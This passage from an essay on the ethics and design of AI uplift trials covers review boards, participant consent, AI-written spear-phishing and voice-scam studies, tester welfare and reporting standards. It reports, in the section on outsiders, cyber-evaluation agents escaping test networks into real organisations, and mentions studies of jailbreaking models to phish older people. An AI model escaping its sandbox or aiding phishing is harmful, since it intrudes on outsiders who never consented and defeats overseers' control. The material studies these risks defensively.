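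Only a few people will have both the expertise and the clearance to review the withheld details, and they may share the same assumptions about what is dangerous. In software, maintainers provide a further check because they have their own reasons to reject false vulnerability reports. Anthropic regards the number of patches as a more reliable measure than its contractors' confirmations. Biology has no equivalent of the maintainer, so the choice of reviewer matters more.

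## Duties to participants, staff and outsiders

Unlike reviewers who read withheld material after an experiment is over, an ethics board sees the plan beforehand and can refuse to let the experiment start. But ethics boards exist mainly to protect participants, and an uplift study can also harm the staff who run it and outsiders who don't know about it.

### What an ethics board checks

An ethics board (called an institutional review board in the US) asks whether participants understand what they are agreeing to, whether the risks are reasonable, how much participants are paid, who will see their data and whether they can leave. Active Site used Advarra, a company that reviews research for a fee. Advarra approved the trial's plan and every later change to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants gave written consent and learned that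 they could withdraw without penalty and keep their pay for the time they had spent. Some evidently felt free to stay away, since 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions to count as regular attenders.

Participants earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if they completed the study. A bonus helps the research, because dropouts weaken the comparison between groups, but it also puts financial pressure on participants to stay. After a hundred hours in the laboratory, a student who needs the money may carry on despite no longer feeling safe. An hourly wage creates less of this pressure because participants who leave are still paid for the work they have done.

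Privacy is harder to protect in these experiments than in most laboratory studies. Active Site recorded participants' chats, searches and use of programs on the study's computers. It gave them pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", but people may mention their course, job or health to a chatbot, and those details stay in the transcript. More than a year after the trial, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the cloning transcripts and notebooks. Consent forms should therefore explain who else may read the records later.

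The Los Alamos pilot raised a different concern, because its ten participants worked for the laboratory that ran it. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. A review board can reduce the pressure by requiring that managers never learn who declined.

Ethics boards are much less useful for judging how a study's findings might affect society. Under the Common Rule, the main American regulations on research with people, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings as a risk of the research. This makes sense for most studies, because a board could otherwise block research on voting or drug policy because it disliked the likely conclusions. For an uplift study, though, the rule excludes what may be the largest harm. A board can correctly find that no participant is in danger and approve a study whose published results would show attackers which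 step to work on.

Romero-Severson and colleagues note that American research without federal funding may not require formal review by a board, but they recommend it anyway, partly to establish that this kind of research is legitimate. Their advice matters most for AI companies, which usually pay for their own trials.

### Who authorised publication

Active Site filled part of this gap with a ten-person advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the trial's three funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the board.

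According to the paper, the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial, but their representatives sat on the board that decided whether to make the results public. The Frontier Model Forum's seat creates a fairly obvious conflict of interest, because its members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models the trial tested, and those companies would probably prefer a finding of no uplift. Sentinel Bio might have the opposite interest, since an alarming result would strengthen the case for its work. Staff from several AI companies also helped with the trial's design and operations.

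There is still a good case for including funders. The researchers presumably needed the companies' cooperation to use models without safety filters. A representative who sees a dangerous result early can help the companies respond before publication. Funders also know about other studies, including unpublished ones, and may recognise that a detail that looks harmless supplies the missing part of something already public.

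In this case the board let the researchers publish the primary outcome, the less reassuring secondary results and the analysis code. This is mildly encouraging, but publication is easy to authorise when a trial finds no significant uplift, so the decision doesn't show how the board would have handled a large effect.

The influence of the two seats depends on the voting rule. Two members out of ten can't block publication if a majority decides, but either could if the board must be unanimous. Future trials could let funders' representatives speak but not vote. Trials could also limit the board to withholding particular details, and promise beforehand to publish the main result whatever it is.

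### Skills that participants take home

Participants who leave the coffee machine trial able to repair a coffee machine pose no added risk. In the Active Site trial, however, 95 people succeeded at growing human cells, a skill the researchers chose because someone building a virus would need it. Biology students learn the same technique in ordinary courses, so the added risk from each participant is tiny. But researchers who tell funders that a skill is relevant to biological weapons should also acknowledge this when they apply for ethical approval.

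Harmless proxies are the most reliable protection, because they don't depend on anyone's good intentions. Active Site used human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria, and a virus that doesn't cause disease. The tasks did not add up to a dangerous product, and participants never combined the steps into one complete project. The researchers acknowledge that this limits their results, but it also meant that nobody rehearsed the whole process.

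All participants took safety training online and in person before they started. Training can't prevent every beginner's mistake. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the task harder by leaving out ingredients or mislabelling samples, which would make mistakes more likely. Mislabelling also deceives beginners about what they are handling. That could be acceptable if every sample is harmless under either label and participants learn the truth afterwards, but a board should know in advance.

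Screening applicants for dangerous motives is probably of limited use. Active Site's published entry criteria covered age, availability, English, laboratory experience and willingness to follow the rules, but not motives. If one applicant in a million is dangerous, and a background check catches 90% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 11,000 innocent people for every dangerous one it caught. In a trial of 153 people, it would exclude one or two innocent applicants and almost certainly catch nobody. An identity check might still deter someone who wants to stay anonymous, and it costs little.

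Supervision limits what people can do during a study, but it can't stop them from using a skill after the study ends. Active Site held fixed sessions, blocked messages and barred participants from studying the tasks at home, mainly to keep the comparison fair. These measures would also have made it harder for a participant to use the laboratory for something else.

Studies that ask people to plan an attack can't rely on a harmless proxy if the plan is realistic. Researchers can instead give each person only part of the problem, keep all the notes, and choose people who already know most of the relevant biology. Ethics boards generally favour a full debriefing afterwards, but telling participants which steps of their attack plan were wrong would teach them to write a better one. Researchers can tell them the study's purpose, funders and overall result without giving them back a corrected plan.

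### Deceiving people to test phishing

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money, and spear phishing tailors those messages to a particular person. Telling participants everything before a phishing experiment would spoil the test, but debriefing them afterward helps protect them.

In late 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how well AI could do this. They randomly divided 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups of about 25:

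| Emails sent to the group | Personalisation | People who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written and sent by an AI tool | A different email for each person | 54% |
| Written by the AI tool and checked by a person | A different email for each person | 56% |

The first group, which the researchers called the control group, received poor spam rather than the best email an attacker could write without AI, so it was not a control arm in the sense of an uplift study. The comparison with the human experts is closer to a measure of uplift, and in that comparison AI did not increase the click rate. But the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −28 to +28 percentage points. The expert and AI emails also differed in how personal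 they were, and a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the expert emails.

AI made a much clearer difference to the workload. Researching four people and writing each an email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. With the AI tool and human checks, it took 2 minutes 41 seconds of human time, a saving of 92%. Without the checks, it took no human time and cost about four cents per email. The 34 minutes was for individually tailored emails, though, whereas the experts in the experiment wrote one message for everybody. The models are also long out of date, so the click rates are mainly of historical interest.

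Participants signed up through flyers and university mailing lists for a $5 gift card or charity donation. They gave their affiliation and field of work, which the researchers said they would use to send "targeted marketing emails". The researchers did not say that the emails would imitate phishing, or that they would record clicks and disguise the sender's address. The ethics board agreed that this deception was necessary, because people who expect phishing look for it.

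*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes the debriefing. Every link was safe and led to a survey with information about the study. After the study, the researchers told participants about the tracking, the four types of email and how their public information could expose them to attack. They also explained that clicking a link is normal behaviour and nothing to be ashamed of.

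This deception was probably acceptable, since the emails could do little direct damage and the researchers corrected the false impression quickly. The phrase "marketing emails" is the hardest part to defend, because it gave people a false description when a vaguer one might have worked. Heiding and colleagues report that nobody complained and that several participants thanked them. That is only modest evidence that nobody minded, because 41 of the 101 participants neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, and someone who felt foolish might not write to say so. A board could also require researchers to let participants withdraw their data after the debriefing, when they first learn what they agreed to.

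The researchers withheld the tool's source code and its prompts because criminals could use them, and offered to help other researchers repeat the work.

### Older people and telephone scams

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, gave participants a vaguer description of their study. The 108 older volunteers in California agreed to take part in "a behavioral study on emails" and each received one to three AI-written messages. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link and immediately saw a web page explaining that this was part of a study. An ethics board had approved the plan. The researchers acknowledge that people who knew they were in an email study may have been unusually cautious.

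Nobody received human-written phishing emails for comparison, so the 11% measures how often the emails succeeded, not uplift. It also can't show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the two groups received different emails and were recruited differently.

Testing older people makes sense because criminals target them, but it requires more care. Someone who has recently lost money to a scam may find a simulated one distressing. Telling participants about the simulation as soon as they click shortens any distress, but members of the same club may then warn each other and lower the click rate. According to Carrier Management, an insurance publication that carried a Reuters report on the study, the volunteers were unpaid and the researchers took no money or banking information.

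Reuters journalists also helped to recruit and interview participants. The journalists and researchers didn't pay each other, but a journalist's interest in a good story may conflict with a participant's wish for privacy. The paper gives one interviewee's age and former profession, which might be enough for his neighbours to recognise him. Consent to the emails doesn't automatically cover this kind of publicity, so researchers should ask for separate consent.

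Telephone scams are harder to test safely because a caller can ask for secrets directly. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), a study of AI-run scam calls, rejected extracting real people's data as "ethically untenable". Instead, participants watched a short video about an invented scenario and then took a call that put only fictitious information at risk. They did not know whether the caller was malicious. Using fictitious information removes most of the danger, but people may guard an invented password less carefully than their own.

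A later experiment by Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), reported in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, had 4,100 American adults listen to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts instead of receiving calls. Across five types of scam, 16.5% of people said they would or might comply, and the figure reached 36% when the caller pretended to be a relative in distress. The survey allowed a very large sample with little risk to anyone, but it measured what people predicted they would do, and saying they might comply is very different from sending money. Someone calmly answering a questionnaire may also behave quite differently from someone who thinks his sister is in danger.

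### What testers see and what they may say

People who test models for a company are usually employees or consultants, not research participants, so an ethics board may never consider their welfare. They may spend days reading plans for mass murder, including some they prompted the model to write. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased model that answered questions he had not thought to ask. SFist, a San Francisco news site, quotes him as saying it did so with a "level of deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling".

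One expert's reaction can't show how often testers suffer lasting harm, but companies can take some cheap precautions without waiting for better evidence. They can tell testers beforehand what kind of material to expect, limit their hours, and let them stop without losing their contracts. Confidentiality makes the work lonelier, because testers can't discuss a bad day with friends. Confidentiality agreements should at least allow them to talk to a doctor or counsellor.

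Companies have good reasons to keep some of a tester's findings secret, including the name of a model that still gives dangerous help. But Relman's agreement also covered the company's name, so the public heard only that an expert was worried about an unnamed company's product. Customers and regulators couldn't tell which company to ask for an explanation, and the company escaped most of the pressure his criticism might have created.

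A better agreement would treat hazardous details separately from the tester's judgement. It could keep prompts, answers and pathogen names secret indefinitely, but let the tester report a serious danger to a government agency at once. After a fixed period, the tester could say publicly which company had received the warning and whether its response was adequate. The company would have time to fix the problem before it drew public attention, much as software maintainers do under coordinated disclosure. Testers can be wrong, but the company would be free to publish a reply.

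### People who never agreed to take part

Even a small phishing experiment affects outsiders. The AI tool in the 2024 study researched each target online, and for 4% of targets, about two people, it profiled somebody else, who had not signed up for the study. The tool's sample profile also has a section on the target's colleagues, who had not consented either. The human experts used the name of a well-known university in their email, which could have made recipients more suspicious of the university's real messages.

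The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, offers a better starting point for such cases than a consent form does. It adapts the principles of medical and behavioural research ethics to computing, where an experiment can easily affect people the researchers never meet. It is guidance and not law. Its four principles apply to the test of a cyber agent roughly as follows:

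| Principle | What it would mean for the test |
|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Keep the agent away from systems and data whose owners have not agreed to the test |
| Beneficence | Reduce likely harm beforehand, and repair any harm that still occurs |
| Justice | Don't leave a small organisation to pay for a test that benefits an AI company |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law, and give a public account of what happened |

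Cyber agents put outsiders at greater risk than a stray phishing profile does, because an agent that leaves its test network may attack a real one. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which agents under cyber evaluation had reached real organisations. An organisation reached this way never consented, can't withdraw, and may not know that the intruder is part of an experiment.

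Ordinary ethics review could easily miss this danger. A cyber evaluation of this kind has no human participants, so a team might reasonably conclude that it doesn't need a board, whereas a study that sends harmless emails to 101 volunteers does. The number of runs also makes rare failures likely. If each run has a one in a thousand chance of reaching an outside system, and the runs are independent, then over 1,000 runs

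chance of at least one escape = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Fifty runs without trouble are little evidence that a thousand will be safe. Before the test, the team should have someone other than the agent's developers check that the network is closed, and put a named person in charge of stopping every run at once.

After an agent escapes its test environment, the team should stop similar tests until it understands the cause, because the same fault may affect other runs. The team should promptly tell the affected organisation which systems the agent reached, what it copied or changed, and how to remove anything it left behind. The organisation needs these technical details even if the public should get only an outline. If the organisation paid investigators because it mistook the escape for a criminal attack, the company that ran the test should cover that cost.

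Prompt notice matters even when the agent did no obvious damage. The affected organisation has to decide whether to reset passwords, warn its customers or report a breach, and it can't decide well if the testers wait until they finish their own investigation. A team that discovers an escape months later in old logs should still notify the organisation, which may never have noticed the intrusion and may still have the same weakness.

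## What a corrected experiment requires

A corrected experiment repairs a known fault in an earlier comparison, such as a missing control group. The coffee machine trial had several faults. With thirty people in each group it could detect only a very large effect, nobody had to buy a spare part, and the plan didn't say which AI model people would use. A better version can keep the harmless machine and fix the rest. Each participant now gets a broken machine, household tools and a catalogue from a shop that the researchers run, and has eight hours to find the fault, order the right part and fit it. (The details and numbers of this trial are again invented.)

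### The attacker, the groups and the model

The researchers first write down the threat model, which is still the landlord who wants to repair his own boiler, now with a small budget and nobody to ask. They also decide which result would matter. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state, ideally before testing, which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. Here the company might say it will restrict repair advice if AI at least doubles the success rate. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested also asking specialists and decision-makers beforehand how good the proxy is. Their answers are harder to dismiss later if they gave them before anyone knew the result.

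The new task covers the whole repair and gives few instructions. The researchers could instead test one step in depth, such as fitting the part from a clear guide, but they would learn less about whether the landlord could finish the whole repair. McCaslin and colleagues present this as a trade-off with no best answer, though many of the practitioners they spoke to distrusted tasks done only on paper.

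Random assignment largely matches the groups. Researchers can match them more closely by sorting recruits into frequent and occasional chatbot users and randomizing within each category. All participants take the same short course on using AI. If only the AI group took it, the course might also teach them something about the task, and the researchers would mistakenly attribute the resulting improvement to the model.

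Participants work on locked-down laptops, which block AI sites for the control group. Afterwards, the researchers let participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty, an idea from the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. The main analysis should still include those who broke the rules, to keep the groups comparable, but a second analysis can leave them out.

Each person also needs their own equipment. In a biology laboratory, one careless participant can contaminate a shared work cabinet and ruin the samples of whoever uses it next. Several failures then have a single cause, so the trial provides less information than it would if the same number of people had worked independently.

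The researchers choose one model and ask the provider to guarantee that the same version stays available until the last session. They record its version, settings, tools, safety filters and standing instructions. Independent teams may struggle to get this guarantee. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often receive limited access and information, and little time. A team without a guarantee can ask the model the same harmless questions every morning and look for sudden changes in the answers, though this will miss subtle ones.

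The team also has to fix the level of effort it puts into elicitation. It decides how long the AI course lasts, whether the filters are off, and whether people can upload photographs, and it tests the chat program before anyone depends on it. It has to put comparable effort into the control group, including providing good ordinary tools and a reason to keep trying.

### The pilot and the sample size

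Before recruiting hundreds of people, the researchers run a pilot in which forty people try the task without AI. They will probably find confusing instructions, and they get a first estimate of the base rate, the share of people who succeed without AI. An interviewee at an AI company suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could join pilots as extra participants. Agents can find loopholes in a task cheaply, but they can't show how often people will succeed at hands-on work.

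Even forty people give only a rough estimate of the base rate. If four succeed, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%. To detect a doubling, the trial would need about 800 people in each group if the true rate is 3%, but only about 60 if it is 24%. The researchers can therefore plan a second check partway through the trial, in which they look at the combined success rate of both groups and recruit more people if it is lower than expected. This hardly affects the risk of a false positive, because they don't see how the groups differ.

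The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a statistical power of 80%. Suppose the new task is as hard as the three core tasks in the Active Site trial, which 6.6% of the control group completed. To detect a doubling to 13.2%,

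n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

The Active Site trial had 77 people with AI and 76 without. By the same approximation, groups of that size have only about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling. A laboratory trial with two groups of 317 (634 people) would cost nearly $8 million at Active Site's average of roughly $12,400 per participant. Fisher's exact test, which Active Site used, is stricter and would require about 347 people in each group.

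The base rate matters enormously when researchers are looking for a doubling:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 317 |
| 10% | 20% | about 196 |
| 20% | 40% | about 78 |

Results from an easier task may not carry over, because a model that helps with an easy repair may be useless for a hard one. Researchers could instead keep the hard task and count how many stages each person completes. This uses information from people who fail, so it often needs fewer participants. The researchers would have to show that the stages matter to the attacker, though, because partial progress may be of little use, as a half-repaired boiler is to a landlord.

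### Promises made before the results

The researchers then publicly register the primary outcome, such as the share of people in each group whose machine brews coffee within eight hours. This share counts everyone assigned to a group and treats dropouts as failures. The registration also names the statistical test, the secondary outcomes, the rule for handling faulty equipment and any plan to stop early. If the plan for a more dangerous study is sensitive, the team can register it privately with a credible third party, which McCaslin and colleagues accept as an alternative to a public statement.

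Blinding the scorers is easy here. Staff number the machines and shuffle them, and someone who wasn't in the room runs them. The analysts see only "group X" and "group Y" until their code is finished. Written plans are harder to disguise because scorers may recognize a chatbot's style. A team can ask scorers to guess which group each plan came from and publish how often they were right. If they guess correctly 80% of the time, the blinding has largely failed.

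Before seeing any results, the team also agrees which numbers to publish and which details to withhold. A harmless task, such as one involving a coffee machine, requires no secrecy, but for a dangerous task the agreement should name the person who settles disputes, preferably someone who doesn't work for the developer.

### Corrections and changes

Suppose the researchers discover after the trial that the shop sent some people the wrong part even though they had ordered the right one. They should check every order in both groups, with the group names still hidden, and publish the counts before and after the correction.

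The final report includes every planned outcome, even the uninteresting ones. It also lists every change to the plan, with the date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then. Readers need these details because an extra hour added after a power cut is reasonable, but an extra hour added after the analysts knew that the AI group was slower would be a reason to distrust the trial.

### What the reporting standards cover

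No published standard covers all of these steps. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is the most specific to AI and dangerous capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat, the construction of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A model report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in the report counts, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that readers must look up in another paper.

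STREAM measures only how well a company describes its tests. A company that fully described a poor test could score highly, and a high score doesn't mean the model is safe. The first version applies only to question benchmarks in chemistry and biology. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, much of which appears in the steps above. Under this advice, researchers should explain how they chose the task, whom they recruited and how, what the study had the statistical power to show, and what they did to prevent cheating. The advice has no scoring system, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting the main criteria isn't sufficient for an uplift study.

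Medicine has a more mature model for reporting the trial itself in CONSORT 2025, the latest version of a guideline for randomised trials first published in 1996. According to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary from a European clinical research network, it consists of a 30-item checklist and a diagram of what happened to the participants. Subjects covered by the new items include data sharing and conflicts of interest.

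The *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes several items that would expose common problems in uplift studies. It requires researchers to report how many people in each group were randomly assigned, received the intended treatment and were included in the primary outcome analysis, with reasons for any losses. Researchers must also describe what each group actually received. In an uplift study, that would include a model update halfway through or the use of a chatbot by the control group. But CONSORT is a guideline for healthcare trials, and it has no items on prompting or safety filters and no method for handling details that could help an attacker.

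AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, deals mainly with the relationship between an outside tester and an AI company. Transluce's notice for the forum's launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it complies. SecureBio asks for models close to the version customers will get, and for versions without safeguards. It accepts no payment that depends on the results, chooses its own methods and controls its own conclusions. Companies may see a report early and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. When SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

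These rules would have settled several of the disputes described earlier, at least for testers with enough bargaining power to insist on them. However, SecureBio's account does not cover control groups or sample sizes, so a tester could probably follow the rules and still run an unfair comparison. SecureBio is also describing its own conduct, which is weaker evidence than an outside check would be.

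| Standard | Main use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Describing chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | Full criteria for uplift studies, and any judgement of the test's quality |
| CONSORT 2025 | Reporting randomised trials | Elicitation, safeguards and information hazards |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it | Access, independence and disclosure for outside testers | The design of the comparison |

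A team running an uplift study could use CONSORT for the trial, STREAM's appendix for the AI and AEF-1 for its contract with the developer. Newer official guidance doesn't provide a single standard for such studies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), to which Australia's AI safety institute contributed, covers tests that computers score without direct human judgement.

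### An audit of three model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people independently assessed most of the benchmarks, all three researchers settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

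Of the 23 criteria, eight were each fully met by at least one report for at least one benchmark, and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Scores for individual benchmarks were much lower than these combined totals. For any single benchmark, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23.

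An unexplained choice of test can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

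The audit has limitations. All three auditors helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues also chose unusually detailed reports, so the average company was probably doing worse. They excluded uplift studies, so the audit can't show how well companies report those. Still, it shows that companies could improve quickly by copying each other. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human score, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

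### The objection that trials go out of date

The main objection to large trials is that nobody will still be using the model by the time the results appear. Paskov and colleagues report that a rigorous study of a long task can take months or years from design to completion. At Active Site's rate of 153 people every eight weeks, a laboratory would need nearly eight months to test 634 people, not counting design and analysis. A company can't delay every release for that long, and its competitors won't delay theirs.

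The objection is stronger against some results than others. If a trial finds that a model with its filters off doubled novices' success, the finding remains useful, because later models will probably help at least as much. A finding of no uplift becomes outdated much faster, because even if it was correct for a 2025 model, it may be very weak evidence about a 2026 one.

A fixed snapshot, which is a preserved version of a model, keeps the product from changing during the trial, but it doesn't make the result any more current. Snapshots are more valuable after the trial, if the provider keeps them available, because a new trial can then test the old and new models side by side. Researchers can then check whether cheap automated tests predict the difference in how much the two models help people.

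Shared task libraries could shorten the delay, because a team with a ready-made task could start recruiting almost at once. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that organisations could also share the cost of designing and checking tasks, with "huge economies of scale". But tasks could leak, and models could then learn the answers during training. SecureBio keeps some of its evaluation tasks entirely private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others. A library for uplift studies would need a similar reserve of private tasks, and experts would have to spend time replacing leaked tasks.

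Interim analyses let a trial stop early if the effect is large, but each extra look at the results raises the risk of a false alarm. Testing at the usual 5% threshold both halfway through and at the end raises that risk to about 8%. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the first look, with a threshold of about 0.5% halfway and 4.8% at the end. Under this rule, the trial of 634 people would stop halfway only about one time in five if AI doubled the success rate, and almost always if AI quadrupled it. Interim analyses therefore give early warning of the largest effects but save little time on moderate ones. Trials that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect, since a lucky run of successes makes stopping more likely.

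Researchers could also run small trials and combine the results later. Four trials with 80 people in each group contain about as many people as one large trial, and the first could produce results within months. Each trial needs its own control group, the same task and the same primary outcome, and the researchers must publish all four whatever the results. If each trial tests a newer model, the combined average may not describe any of the models. For example, uplifts of 0, 4, 8 and 12 percentage points average 6, which is half the uplift for the newest model. The researchers should therefore also report the trend across models, although four small trials will measure it poorly.

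When a company releases a new product to some customers before others for practical reasons, researchers can also compare the two groups at little extra cost. This comparison may work for office tasks, but it is much less useful for attacks, because they are rare and nobody should allow one to proceed just to measure it.

These replies justify running a large trial occasionally, to find out how far the quicker tests can be trusted, and running small trials in between. A large trial is still too slow to use for every release decision.

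### Why an old control group will not do

The most obvious shortcut, keeping last year's control group and recruiting people only for the new model, would confound the effect of AI with any other difference between the two years, because participants would not have been randomly assigned to the two groups.

Suppose 40% of last year's control group repaired the coffee machine. Someone has since posted a good video about the fault, so 55% of people would now succeed without AI. If 70% succeed with the new model, the true uplift is 15 points, but a comparison with the old group gives 30. The comparison can also understate uplift. If this year's recruits are less handy and only 30% would succeed without AI, the true uplift is 40 points, but the comparison still gives 30.

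Both the internet and the participants change over time. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that even the same participants, brought back after six months, would perform differently because they would be more familiar with language models.

Recruiting a few new people to check the old result doesn't help much. If 55% of a new control group of thirty succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 37% to 73%. That range includes the old rate of 40%, so the researchers could easily miss a change large enough to double the apparent uplift.

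Updating the control group can also hide the total gain from AI. If each year's control group gets the previous year's AI model, five yearly trials might each find an uplift of 5 points while the total gain over having no AI reaches 25. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by publishing each group's success rate as well as the difference, and by keeping at least one control group without AI.

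Researchers can validly compare several models against one control group if everyone takes part at the same time. Three separate trials with 317 people in each group would need 1,902 people, while three AI groups sharing one control group would need 1,268. Earlier results can help with planning by providing a starting estimate of the base rate.

### What to keep when expert time is short

A team with little expert time should use it first on the threat model and the task, because careful statistics can't fix a trial whose task has nothing to do with what stops attackers. An afternoon with two specialists who disagree may improve the trial more than a month of grading.

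The next priority is a control group that the team recruits at the same time and assigns at random. A small but fair trial gives an imprecise answer, which later trials can make more precise. Combining trials that share the same bias doesn't remove it, and only makes people more confident in a wrong answer. A team that can't afford both fairness and size should therefore put fairness first, as long as it says plainly which effects it could have missed.

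Pre-registration, a fixed model version and publication of every planned outcome come next because they need little specialist time. A competent statistician and a careful administrator can do most of the work. There is no good reason to skip these steps, even in the smallest trial.

Expert grading is the best place to save time. Two experts who each spent half an hour on each of 634 written plans would need 634 hours in total. Checking whether a coffee machine brews coffee takes no expert, so a task with a physical result can free most of that time for a longer pilot. If the task requires a written answer, the team can have one expert grade each plan on one question instead of twelve, and a second expert check a random sample from both groups.

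A team can also cut extra models, scenarios and outcomes, and should do so if it can barely answer one question. Each addition divides the same participants into smaller comparisons or gives the experts more to mark.
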